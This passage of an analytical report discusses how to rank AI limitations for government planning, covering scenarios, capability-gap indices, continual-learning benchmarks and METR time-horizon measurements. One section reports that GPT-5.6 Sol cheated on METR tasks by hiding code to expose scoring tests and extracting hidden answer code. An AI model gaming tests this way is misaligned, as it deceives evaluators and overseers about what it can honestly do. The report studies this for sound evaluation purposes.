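The order of tasks could matter. For example, say AI can do five hours of a ten-hour job, and a person spends half an hour on instructions and checking each time they hand work to it. If the AI's five hours are consecutive, there is one handover, the person works 5.5 hours, and the job speeds up by a factor of 1.8. If they alternate hour by hour with the person's work, there are five handovers, the person works 7.5 hours, and the factor is only 1.3. The simple formula gives 2 in both cases.

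The order of tasks affects the ranking of limitations. In the alternating version, an advance that let AI do a one-hour human task between two automated ones would save an hour and a half, because it would also remove a half-hour handover. The same advance at the start or end of the job might save only the hour. An evaluator who has a list of tasks but doesn't know their order can't tell these cases apart.

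People may also use the time they save to do their remaining tasks better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* cites a 2026 model by Gans and Goldfarb in which workers do this, and as a result automation happens in large steps. A teacher who no longer marks homework might spend the extra hours with struggling pupils. Lessons would take as long as before, so a measure of speed would show no benefit even if the pupils learned more.

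Large economic models have trouble with such changes. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, uses one constant for how far human and AI labour complement each other, and acknowledges that the real patterns are probably much richer and will change over time. The weak-link calculation is therefore best for finding the tasks that would hold back a job if nothing else changed. Evaluators should then ask the people who do the job whether their employer could reorder, simplify or drop those tasks.

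### Two futures with the same total score

Comparing possible futures for AI as a whole requires the same care. Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and don't assign probabilities. They rate each scenario on the OECD's nine capability indicators, and add variants in which some abilities advance more or less than others.

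Two variants of the continued-progress scenario are especially useful for ranking limitations. In "Forgetful AI", systems improve at most things but remain poor at learning and remembering. In "Digital-Only AI", they improve at mental work but remain poor at physical tasks. The table shows the six abilities whose levels differ across the original scenario and these two variants. It omits language, creativity, and metacognition and critical thinking, which reach level 4 in all three.

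| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | **2** | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 4 | **3** | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 4 | **3** | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 4 | 4 | **3** |
| Manipulation | 2 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Total for all nine abilities | 22 | 33 | 30 | 30 |

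Each variant scores three points lower than the main scenario. The variants call for quite different policies, which the totals alone don't show.

With Digital-Only AI, an accountancy firm might hand whole projects to AI, since systems in the main scenario can do many digital tasks that take a person about a month. A government could reasonably retrain office workers as electricians or care assistants, and it should not count on robots to relieve a shortage of carers. With Forgetful AI, accountants' jobs would be safer, because a person would still have to supply the background to a system that can't retain what it learns about a client. Robots would be better at working in moderately cluttered spaces, so the same retraining scheme could move people out of jobs that AI can't fully do and into jobs where robots are improving.

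The three lost points also have different causes. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the lower social score in Forgetful AI to poor memory, since a system needs to remember people to deal with them naturally, and they say advanced problem solving suffers for a similar reason. These dependencies resemble the arrows that Cremer and Whittlestone drew from flexible memory. If this explanation is right, overcoming the memory limitation would recover all three points. The connection is looser in Digital-Only AI, where Hobbs and colleagues say only that slow progress on physical tasks could go together with slow progress in interpreting complex real-world scenes.

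All these levels are hypothetical, and a point on one OECD scale isn't equivalent to a point on another, so the equal totals are partly an accident of the scales. The comparison is useful because it shows the pattern of strengths.

Part of the slowest scenario is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues estimated that if progress stalled, leading systems in 2030 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person four hours. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives a measured figure of about 12 hours for February 2026. A government should not plan around the four-hour figure, although progress could still stall at this higher level and software may not be typical of other work.

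Unlike the OECD's scenarios, those from the British Government Office for Science combine AI capability with five other uncertainties: who has access to AI, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces workers, and how much countries cooperate. Two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, assume that AI outperforms people at the same minority of mental tasks. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, adoption is much wider, many more workers lose their jobs, and security measures are less effective. Overcoming a limitation can therefore have very different consequences even when the resulting ability is the same.

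The Government Office for Science recommends using its scenarios for stress-testing, which means trying out a policy in each scenario to see where it fails. The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that departments can add their own. Stress-testing can also help rank limitations. The retraining scheme works with Digital-Only AI and may fail with Forgetful AI, so the ministry responsible for it should test memory and physical skill before creativity, which is at the same level in both. The ministry could not have learned this from the British trajectories alone, because their definitions refer only to mental tasks.

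### Which advance would expose the most jobs

A labour ministry needs to consider hundreds of occupations, too many to write scenarios for by hand. The more systematic OECD AI exposure measure compares the levels AI has reached on the nine indicators with the levels each occupation requires, and summarises the difference in an AI Capability Gap index. The gap is smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and other tasks that people can reduce to rules, and largest for occupations that depend on judgement in context, understanding people, complex decisions and responsibility.

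The index describes current AI, but a ministry can also use it to estimate the effects of an advance by raising AI's level on one indicator, recalculating the gaps, and counting the workers affected. The following example uses invented figures and a simpler index than the OECD's. In the simpler index, the gap is the number of levels that AI still lacks.

| Occupation | Workers | Learning | Social interaction | Manipulation | Total gap |
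|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerks | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Insurance advisers | 200,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Warehouse pickers | 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Care assistants | 300,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ministry can now compare advances of one level each.

| Advance | Workers whose gap narrows | Workers whose gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Social interaction | 500,000 | 0 |
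| Manipulation | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| Learning and social interaction together | 600,000 | 300,000 |

Social interaction ranks first if the ministry counts the gaps that would narrow and last if it counts those that would close. Both counts are useful, because a narrower gap may mean that AI takes over more of a job's tasks, while a closed gap means that AI has all the listed abilities the job requires. The weak-link problem applies again here, since an insurance adviser's gap closes only when AI acquires the last missing ability.

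The ranking changes once the ministry adds a dependency map. If AI is poor at social interaction mainly because it can't remember people, as in Forgetful AI, an advance in learning would also produce the social advance. Learning would then close the gap for 300,000 workers instead of 100,000 and move from second place to first. The ministry needs both tools to see this, because the gap index treats each ability separately and the dependency map doesn't show how many people do each job.

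Even if the gap closed, that would not mean 300,000 people were about to lose their jobs. The OECD cautions that the effects depend on adoption, regulation, changes within organisations and social choice. An advance might also not change who is responsible for a decision. For example, a law requiring a named person to approve a medical prescription would still apply. A ministry should update the OECD's 2024 ratings before it acts on any gap.

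### Bypassing a limitation

So far, overcoming a limitation has meant that AI acquires the missing ability. But people can often get the same result without that ability, perhaps years before AI acquires it.

Continual learning is a good example. In the scenario where progress continues, Hobbs and colleagues expect systems in 2030 to learn on the job to some extent, though less flexibly and automatically than people. Developers would approximate human learning with very long inputs, databases of key facts, and regular automatic retraining. In the Forgetful AI scenario, these substitutes don't work well enough.

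A bookkeeping firm could already keep a file of instructions for each client and have the AI system read it before every job. The system would then follow an instruction from last March without having learned anything. This works for whatever someone thought to write down, but less well for things a human bookkeeper picks up without noticing, such as that one client marks all messages urgent even though none of them are.

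Employers can also change a robot's surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues expect that if progress slows, robots will remain mostly limited to controlled environments such as laboratories and warehouses. A warehouse owner can put every product in a standard box and keep people out of the aisles, so the robot doesn't have to cope with clutter. But a plumber can't redesign each customer's kitchen. The same limitation may therefore stop mattering in one industry while still protecting jobs in another.

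A third way is to have a person do what the AI system can't. If the human part of a job takes 1% of the time, one employee could in principle support a hundred jobs at once. Most of the work would have moved to AI even though the system still had its limitation.

Bypasses complicate the use of canaries. A government that watched only for true continual learning might see no progress, even as client files and retraining gave businesses most of the benefits. Evaluators should therefore test for the result as well as the ability. For the bookkeeper, they could give a system 50 jobs for the same simulated client, check whether it makes fewer mistakes on the last ten than on the first ten, and compare it with a person who did the same jobs. They should also record how the system improved, because a bypass may not do everything the real ability would. A client file might help the system with next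 month's accounts but not help it recognise that a new client has the same problem as an old one.

### Five criteria for comparing candidates

Dependency maps, weak links, scenarios and gap indices each give part of the answer. Evaluators can combine them by asking five questions about each limitation.

| Criterion | Question | What raises the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions affected | Who would act differently if AI overcame or bypassed this limitation? | Expensive or irreversible decisions, and severe harms |
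| Abilities that depend on it | What else would become possible? | Many abilities that AI still lacks, or one very important one |
| Likelihood | Could this happen before the decision takes effect? | Enough doubt that a test result could change the decision |
| Warning time | How long would people have between the test result and the consequences? | Enough time to prepare after a warning, but not to wait and see |
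| Valid test | Can anyone measure progress fairly, at an acceptable cost? | An existing test, or a realistic plan for one |

The first criterion works best as a filter. If no plausible result would change what anyone does, evaluators can drop the limitation from all but the open-ended tests, which have a small part of the budget reserved for them. Scoring each criterion from 1 to 5 and adding up the results would be a mistake. Conscious perception, for example, might get a high total because of the abilities that depend on it, even though no test for it exists.

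A very unlikely advance can rank first, ahead of more probable ones, if the harm would be severe, because the value of information depends on how finely balanced the decision is.

Dependency maps currently handle warning time worse than the other criteria, and Cremer and Whittlestone suggest adding time estimates to the maps. If an arrow from one ability to another represents three years, a test for the first ability gives a ministry time to pass a law. If it represents three weeks, the ministry needs to test for something earlier or have the law ready.

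Continual learning and physical skill, the two limitations that separate the OECD's variants, illustrate how to apply the criteria. Both affect decisions about retraining and education, but on the available maps, more abilities depend on learning. Hobbs and colleagues treat success and failure as plausible for both, so a test of either could change a decision. Advances in learning would probably take effect with less warning, because a developer can send a software update to millions of users in a day, while a company that wants to replace warehouse workers has to buy and install robots. Physical tests also cost more per attempt because they need machines, space and people to reset the objects. On balance, a labour ministry with money for only one new test should probably choose learning, though a health ministry deciding how many care workers to train might reasonably choose physical skill.

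Help with biological weapons would rank near the bottom if abilities were ranked only by how many others depend on them, since hardly any other useful ability requires it. A government should still rank it near the top, because the possible harm is so great and decisions about safeguards depend on whether a model can provide this help. If such a limitation has no valid test, the government should pay someone to develop one, and until the test exists it will have to choose safeguards without a reliable result.

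## Learning and remembering after training

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use, after the main training has ended. People do this in every job. After six months with a client, a bookkeeper makes fewer mistakes than in her first week and spots problems that nobody told her to look for. A language model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, normally stay the same until someone trains it again, so the software around it has to store anything the model learns from users.

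### How a deployed model takes in new information

Suppose a client tells an AI bookkeeper that lunches with customers count as marketing. The instruction can affect later work in four ways.

1. The model reads it in the context window, which holds all the text the model can consider at once. The model can follow the instruction while it stays in the window, and can also pick up patterns from examples there. A new session starts with an empty window.
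2. The harness saves the instruction as a note and puts the note into the window at the start of later sessions.
3. Once there are too many notes to fit, a retrieval program searches them and copies the most relevant ones into the window.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on records of past work, which changes the parameters themselves.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark of the same name, covers all of these with one formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

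(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*).

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *s* for everything the system stores outside them, and *e* for new experience. *U* is the procedure that turns experience into changes. The first three routes change only *s*, so the system has the same underlying skill with its hundredth client as with its first, but more stored information.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) explains the difference by imagining a way to teach the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play. No set of notes would be good enough, because much of the skill can't be put into words. Notes also leave out things that could be written down. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because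 its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change.

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model skills that are hard to put into words, but it usually needs either many examples or practice tasks that a computer can score. Patel's human editors improved without either, by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked.

### Why new training damages old skills

A more basic problem is that fine-tuning on new examples changes parameters that also support many existing skills, and nothing in the training protects those skills.

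Even a model with only two parameters can lose an old answer when it learns a new one. Suppose a model multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, it correctly answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1). If we then train it to answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0), training changes only *a*, because the second input is zero. Once *a* reaches 3, the model gets the new case right but answers 4 for the old one. The values *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 satisfy both cases, and training on both together would have found them.

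Researchers showed in 1989 that neural networks can lose old skills when trained on new ones, an effect now usually called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but a large model has too many skills to rehearse them all each time it learns something new.

Modern language models still forget in this way. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes teaching a model individual facts. Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, both severely damaged the model's performance on general-knowledge questions and on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The model learned more and forgot much less when the researchers changed only a few slots in a special memory layer. In a follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning taught the model little and severely damaged its reasoning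 ability.

Another approach trains a model on answers it has produced itself, which tends to change its parameters less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained this way learned a set of programming problems while keeping most of its ability on three unrelated tests. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) mentions that some researchers claim "near seamless continual learning" for such methods, though it also examines how they fail. Retaining old skills after learning one new set of problems is encouraging, but a model doing a job would have to keep learning to solve new problems for years.

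### What memory tests have found

Most memory benchmarks give a system a long history of conversations and test it with questions about that history. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the histories in LongMemEval are about 115,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, while those in BEAM reach 10 million.

Memory software doesn't necessarily beat giving a model its whole history. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 0.656 on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same model scored 0.666 with the whole history in its context window. Both got about a third of the questions wrong, although the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning. Storing memories in parameters may work better. *RPMem* (2026) reports that, in tests about users' preferences, its method beat both full history and no history by at least 6 percentage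 points on each of five models.

*DyadMem* (2026) helps explain the failures. When researchers gave 20 models the right memories, they answered 78.7% to 96.3% of questions correctly. When the models had to store and find the memories themselves, the average fell to 57.4% for proprietary models and 47.7% for models that anyone can download. The downloadable models saved only about 15% of what they should have, and their main problem was deciding what would matter later.

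A system can remember everything and still be no better at its tasks, so a test of learning has to compare the same system's performance with and without its past experience.

### What learning tests have found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may make up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

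The result is a normalised gain:

gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start).

If a system scores 20% from a fresh start and 40% with experience, its gain is 25%, because it added 20 of a possible 80 points. The best gain across the six fields was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. Dedicated memory software was no better than the plain history. With GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.2% using the memory system Mem0 and 20.1% using the plain history, while a more elaborate system, ACE, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes parameters, so the results provide little evidence about what fine-tuning could add.

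Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five AI agents series of three to five related data problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and history, and another started afresh on every problem. The speed column below compares the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes, so agents that find good solutions early do better.

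| Model | Final score from a fresh start | Effect of experience on speed | Effect of experience on final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. Most of the figures come from a single pair of runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents either their own notes on earlier problems or notes from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated notes improved final scores about as much as the relevant ones. An evaluator who had only compared agents that had their own notes with agents that had none would have credited the improvement to learning about the problems.

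*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. It tested five models on mystery stories, with and without six solved mysteries to learn from. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved with the examples, from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The study also taught models a calculation with one worked example and then changed the inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new cases after seeing the answer, an explanation and code, but 6% after seeing only the answer. It could apply a written method but rarely worked one out from the answer alone. Newer models may do better.

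*Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks that are closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five linked assignments in one professional role, and a system must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt.

These low scores do not show a failure to learn, because the benchmark has no comparison with a system that starts afresh and one failure rules out all later assignments in a task. Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments. Of the later ones it reached, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% at successive levels, so it did not get steadily worse. Grading may also lower the scores. An assignment averages about 27 requirements, and failing one means failing the assignment. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.86% of requirements. If its errors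 were independent, it would judge all 27 correctly only about 42% of the time, but they probably cluster, which would make the problem smaller.

### Whether AI can do without it

Patel considers the lack of continual learning a huge problem. He spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple language tasks such as tidying transcripts. He still hired a person, because the person would improve. He wrote that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stopped then.

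Patel expects enormous effects once models can learn on the job, because copies could pool their experience. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI bookkeeper each handle 20 cases a day. Together they see 20,000 cases in one day, which is as many as a person working 220 days a year would handle in about four and a half years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

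One reply to Patel is that frequent retraining would be enough. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* argued in a comment on Patel's post that developers could fine-tune models on records of real work every week, and later every day. He put the chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028 at 50%, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting, which further training could imitate. He thought that AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples to learn, but is improving in both respects. He also thought that simple fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into a product that was easy to use.

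Long contexts offer another way around the problem. A context window of ten million tokens could hold roughly 7.5 million words, which is more than a year of work (375 working days) for an employee who reads and writes 20,000 words a day. But the LongMemEval results show that a model can miss a third of the answers even with far less text in its context.

Greenblatt's strongest point is that something other than learning limits AI on most useful tasks. He noted in June 2025 that AI could not match programmers who had three hours for a task. By February 2026, the best systems completed 12-hour software tasks about half the time, still without human-like continual learning. So continual learning does not seem essential for all advanced work. Patel's argument is more convincing for jobs that depend on local, mostly unwritten knowledge, where the modest gains from notes and long histories support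 it.

### What it would change for jobs and safety testing

A labour ministry would care about continual learning because it affects how quickly AI could replace people after a company adopts it. Suppose an employee needs 12 minutes to check each job an AI bookkeeper does. If the system learns from her corrections and she needs only 3 minutes after six months, the firm needs a quarter as many checkers for the same work. If checking still takes 12 minutes, the checkers' jobs are safer. The ministry could ask firms to record checking times, which would reveal useful learning whether it came from notes or from new parameters.

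Patel expects plenty of warning because companies have reason to release early, flawed versions. The ministry could start preparing its retraining scheme when companies release such a version, and pay for places once checking times fall in several industries.

Continual learning also makes safety tests before release less informative. If a developer fine-tunes a model every week, an annual evaluation covers one version out of 52. If each customer's copy learns separately, there may be thousands of versions that no evaluator has seen. Forgetting is another risk. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, and later training could weaken that habit, just as it weakens arithmetic skills.

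Even a model with fixed parameters can behave differently once it has accumulated notes. Qin and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption or malicious text saved during one task could affect many later tasks. They saw agents apply old lessons in situations where those lessons no longer held, but they did not test attacks using malicious text. They suggest recording where each memory came from and when it applies.

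A test before release is still worth doing because it can stop a model that is dangerous from the start. But approval should cover a specific version and a specific way of updating it. Evaluators could also test copies that have worked for several simulated months, and repeat a short set of safety tests after each change to the parameters. If the results worsened, the developer could return to the last approved version.

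### A test that separates learning from note-taking

In the simulated bookkeeping test, a system does 50 jobs for one client. Evaluators could extend it by creating 20 clients with different unwritten habits. After each job, the system receives the kind of correction a real client would give. A second copy starts afresh for every job, and a third receives notes about the wrong client. Human bookkeepers do the same work. Evaluators change the order of the jobs between runs so that they don't mistake better results on easy final jobs for learning.

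Plotting the scores against the number of jobs completed gives a learning curve. Its slope shows how quickly a system improves, and the level where it flattens shows how good the system becomes. The test needs 20 clients because ten jobs for one client would leave a margin of error of about 27 points around a score of 75%. Ten jobs for each of 20 clients would reduce the margin to about 6 points, if the results are independent.

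A system that only kept careful notes of its corrections would also produce a rising curve, so the evaluators should add cases that no earlier correction covers directly. If the client has said that lunches with customers count as marketing, a new case might involve theatre tickets for customers. To check retention, the evaluators should test the system again on the first client's work after it has done 50 jobs for others. The scores below are invented.

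| System | First 10 jobs | Last 10 jobs | New kinds of case | First client again, after 50 other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh each time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Takes notes | 50% | 75% | 53% | 74% |
| Learns | 50% | 75% | 70% | 73% |

The last two systems have the same learning curve and remember the first client almost equally well, but they perform differently on the new kinds of case.

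Two further checks cover other ways memory can fail. The client should change one habit halfway through, to see whether the system drops the old rule. The evaluators should also give a fixed test of general skills, such as arithmetic and tax law, before the first job and after the last. If the general score falls from 90% to 80%, the system has lost some of its old skills while gaining new knowledge.

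Finally, the evaluators should give the experienced system's notes to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy immediately does as well as the experienced system on every part of the test, the notes account for the whole improvement, even if that improvement extends to new kinds of case. This matters to a regulator because an inspector can read notes and delete a bad one, but nobody can yet reliably read or remove a change spread across billions of parameters.

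## Working reliably on long tasks without help

A bookkeeping system that has learned a client's habits may still be unable to close a month's accounts on its own. It has to match hundreds of payments to invoices, ask for missing receipts and prepare the tax return. Each step may be easy, but an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI agents, which often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and its measurements of task length are the best-known evidence on this limitation.

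### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail most 100-step tasks. Cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

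Repairing mistakes works just as well as avoiding them. If a system makes an error in 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the seemingly simple things that leading systems struggle with.

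Real errors aren't independent, and this can raise the share of jobs a system completes. A system that averages one mistake per 100-step job might make ten mistakes in one job and none in the next nine. It would then complete 90% of its jobs, far more than the 37% in the table. The per-step error rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing whole tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the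 results, which one can write as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

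The table combines estimates that METR (2026) published in January for its current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with two later ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
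| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for the newest models are therefore somewhat too high.

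The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally, because the test has few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The 2025 results had a similar weakness at shorter lengths, with just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most that year, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even by accident.

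The growth rate is also less certain than a smooth chart makes it look. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The last two estimates were 165 and 109 days under the older task set, because the new tasks made early models look weaker and recent ones stronger. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach a 160-hour working month in about 11 months at the 89-day rate, or in two years at the 196-day rate. A ministry drafting a labour law would want to plan for both possibilities.

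*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published in November 2026, also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

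### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

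METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. It is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

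The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, suits employers best, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is worthless to them. But a model that cheated could sometimes have done the task honestly, so the method can understate its ability. A government worried about dangerous abilities should therefore treat 11.3 hours as a conservative estimate of what the model can do honestly, and assess the cheating separately, because finding loopholes also takes skill.

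METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions. Later, in September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks. Five tasks can reveal a lot about each kind of work, but they are too few to fit a curve with useful intervals.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate on a task of length *t* would then be 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Setting this equal to 80% gives

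*t* = *h* × log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 0.32*h*.

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. The figures below come from METR's older task set. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, collects those for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
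| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

All three models did worse than predicted, and Opus 4.5 fell short by a factor of more than three. Its 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5, while its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The intervals are wide and the models were tested on the same tasks, so this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

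The most likely explanation is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for AI. If a system always failed a fifth of tasks at every length, and had a constant failure rate on the others, its 80% horizon would be zero, but its 50% horizon could still be many hours. GPT-5 always failed a third of tasks, which suggests a milder version of this pattern. Greater care at each step wouldn't be enough for such a system, because it lacks abilities that some tasks require.

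The choice of statistical model matters even more at higher success rates. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's type of curve, drawn through the two measured points, gives about seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar.

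### Results on messier work

Like GDPval's original office tasks, METR's tasks come with clear instructions, which makes them tidier than most real work. A program also scores METR's tasks automatically. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also grew exponentially in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

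The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. People compared the agents' work with the freelancers' and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. A curve through GPT-5's two measured horizons predicts about 21% for software tasks of that length. Later agents have done better, and many of the projects required visual skills that METR barely tests, but the gap is too large to use a software horizon to forecast performance on freelance work in general.

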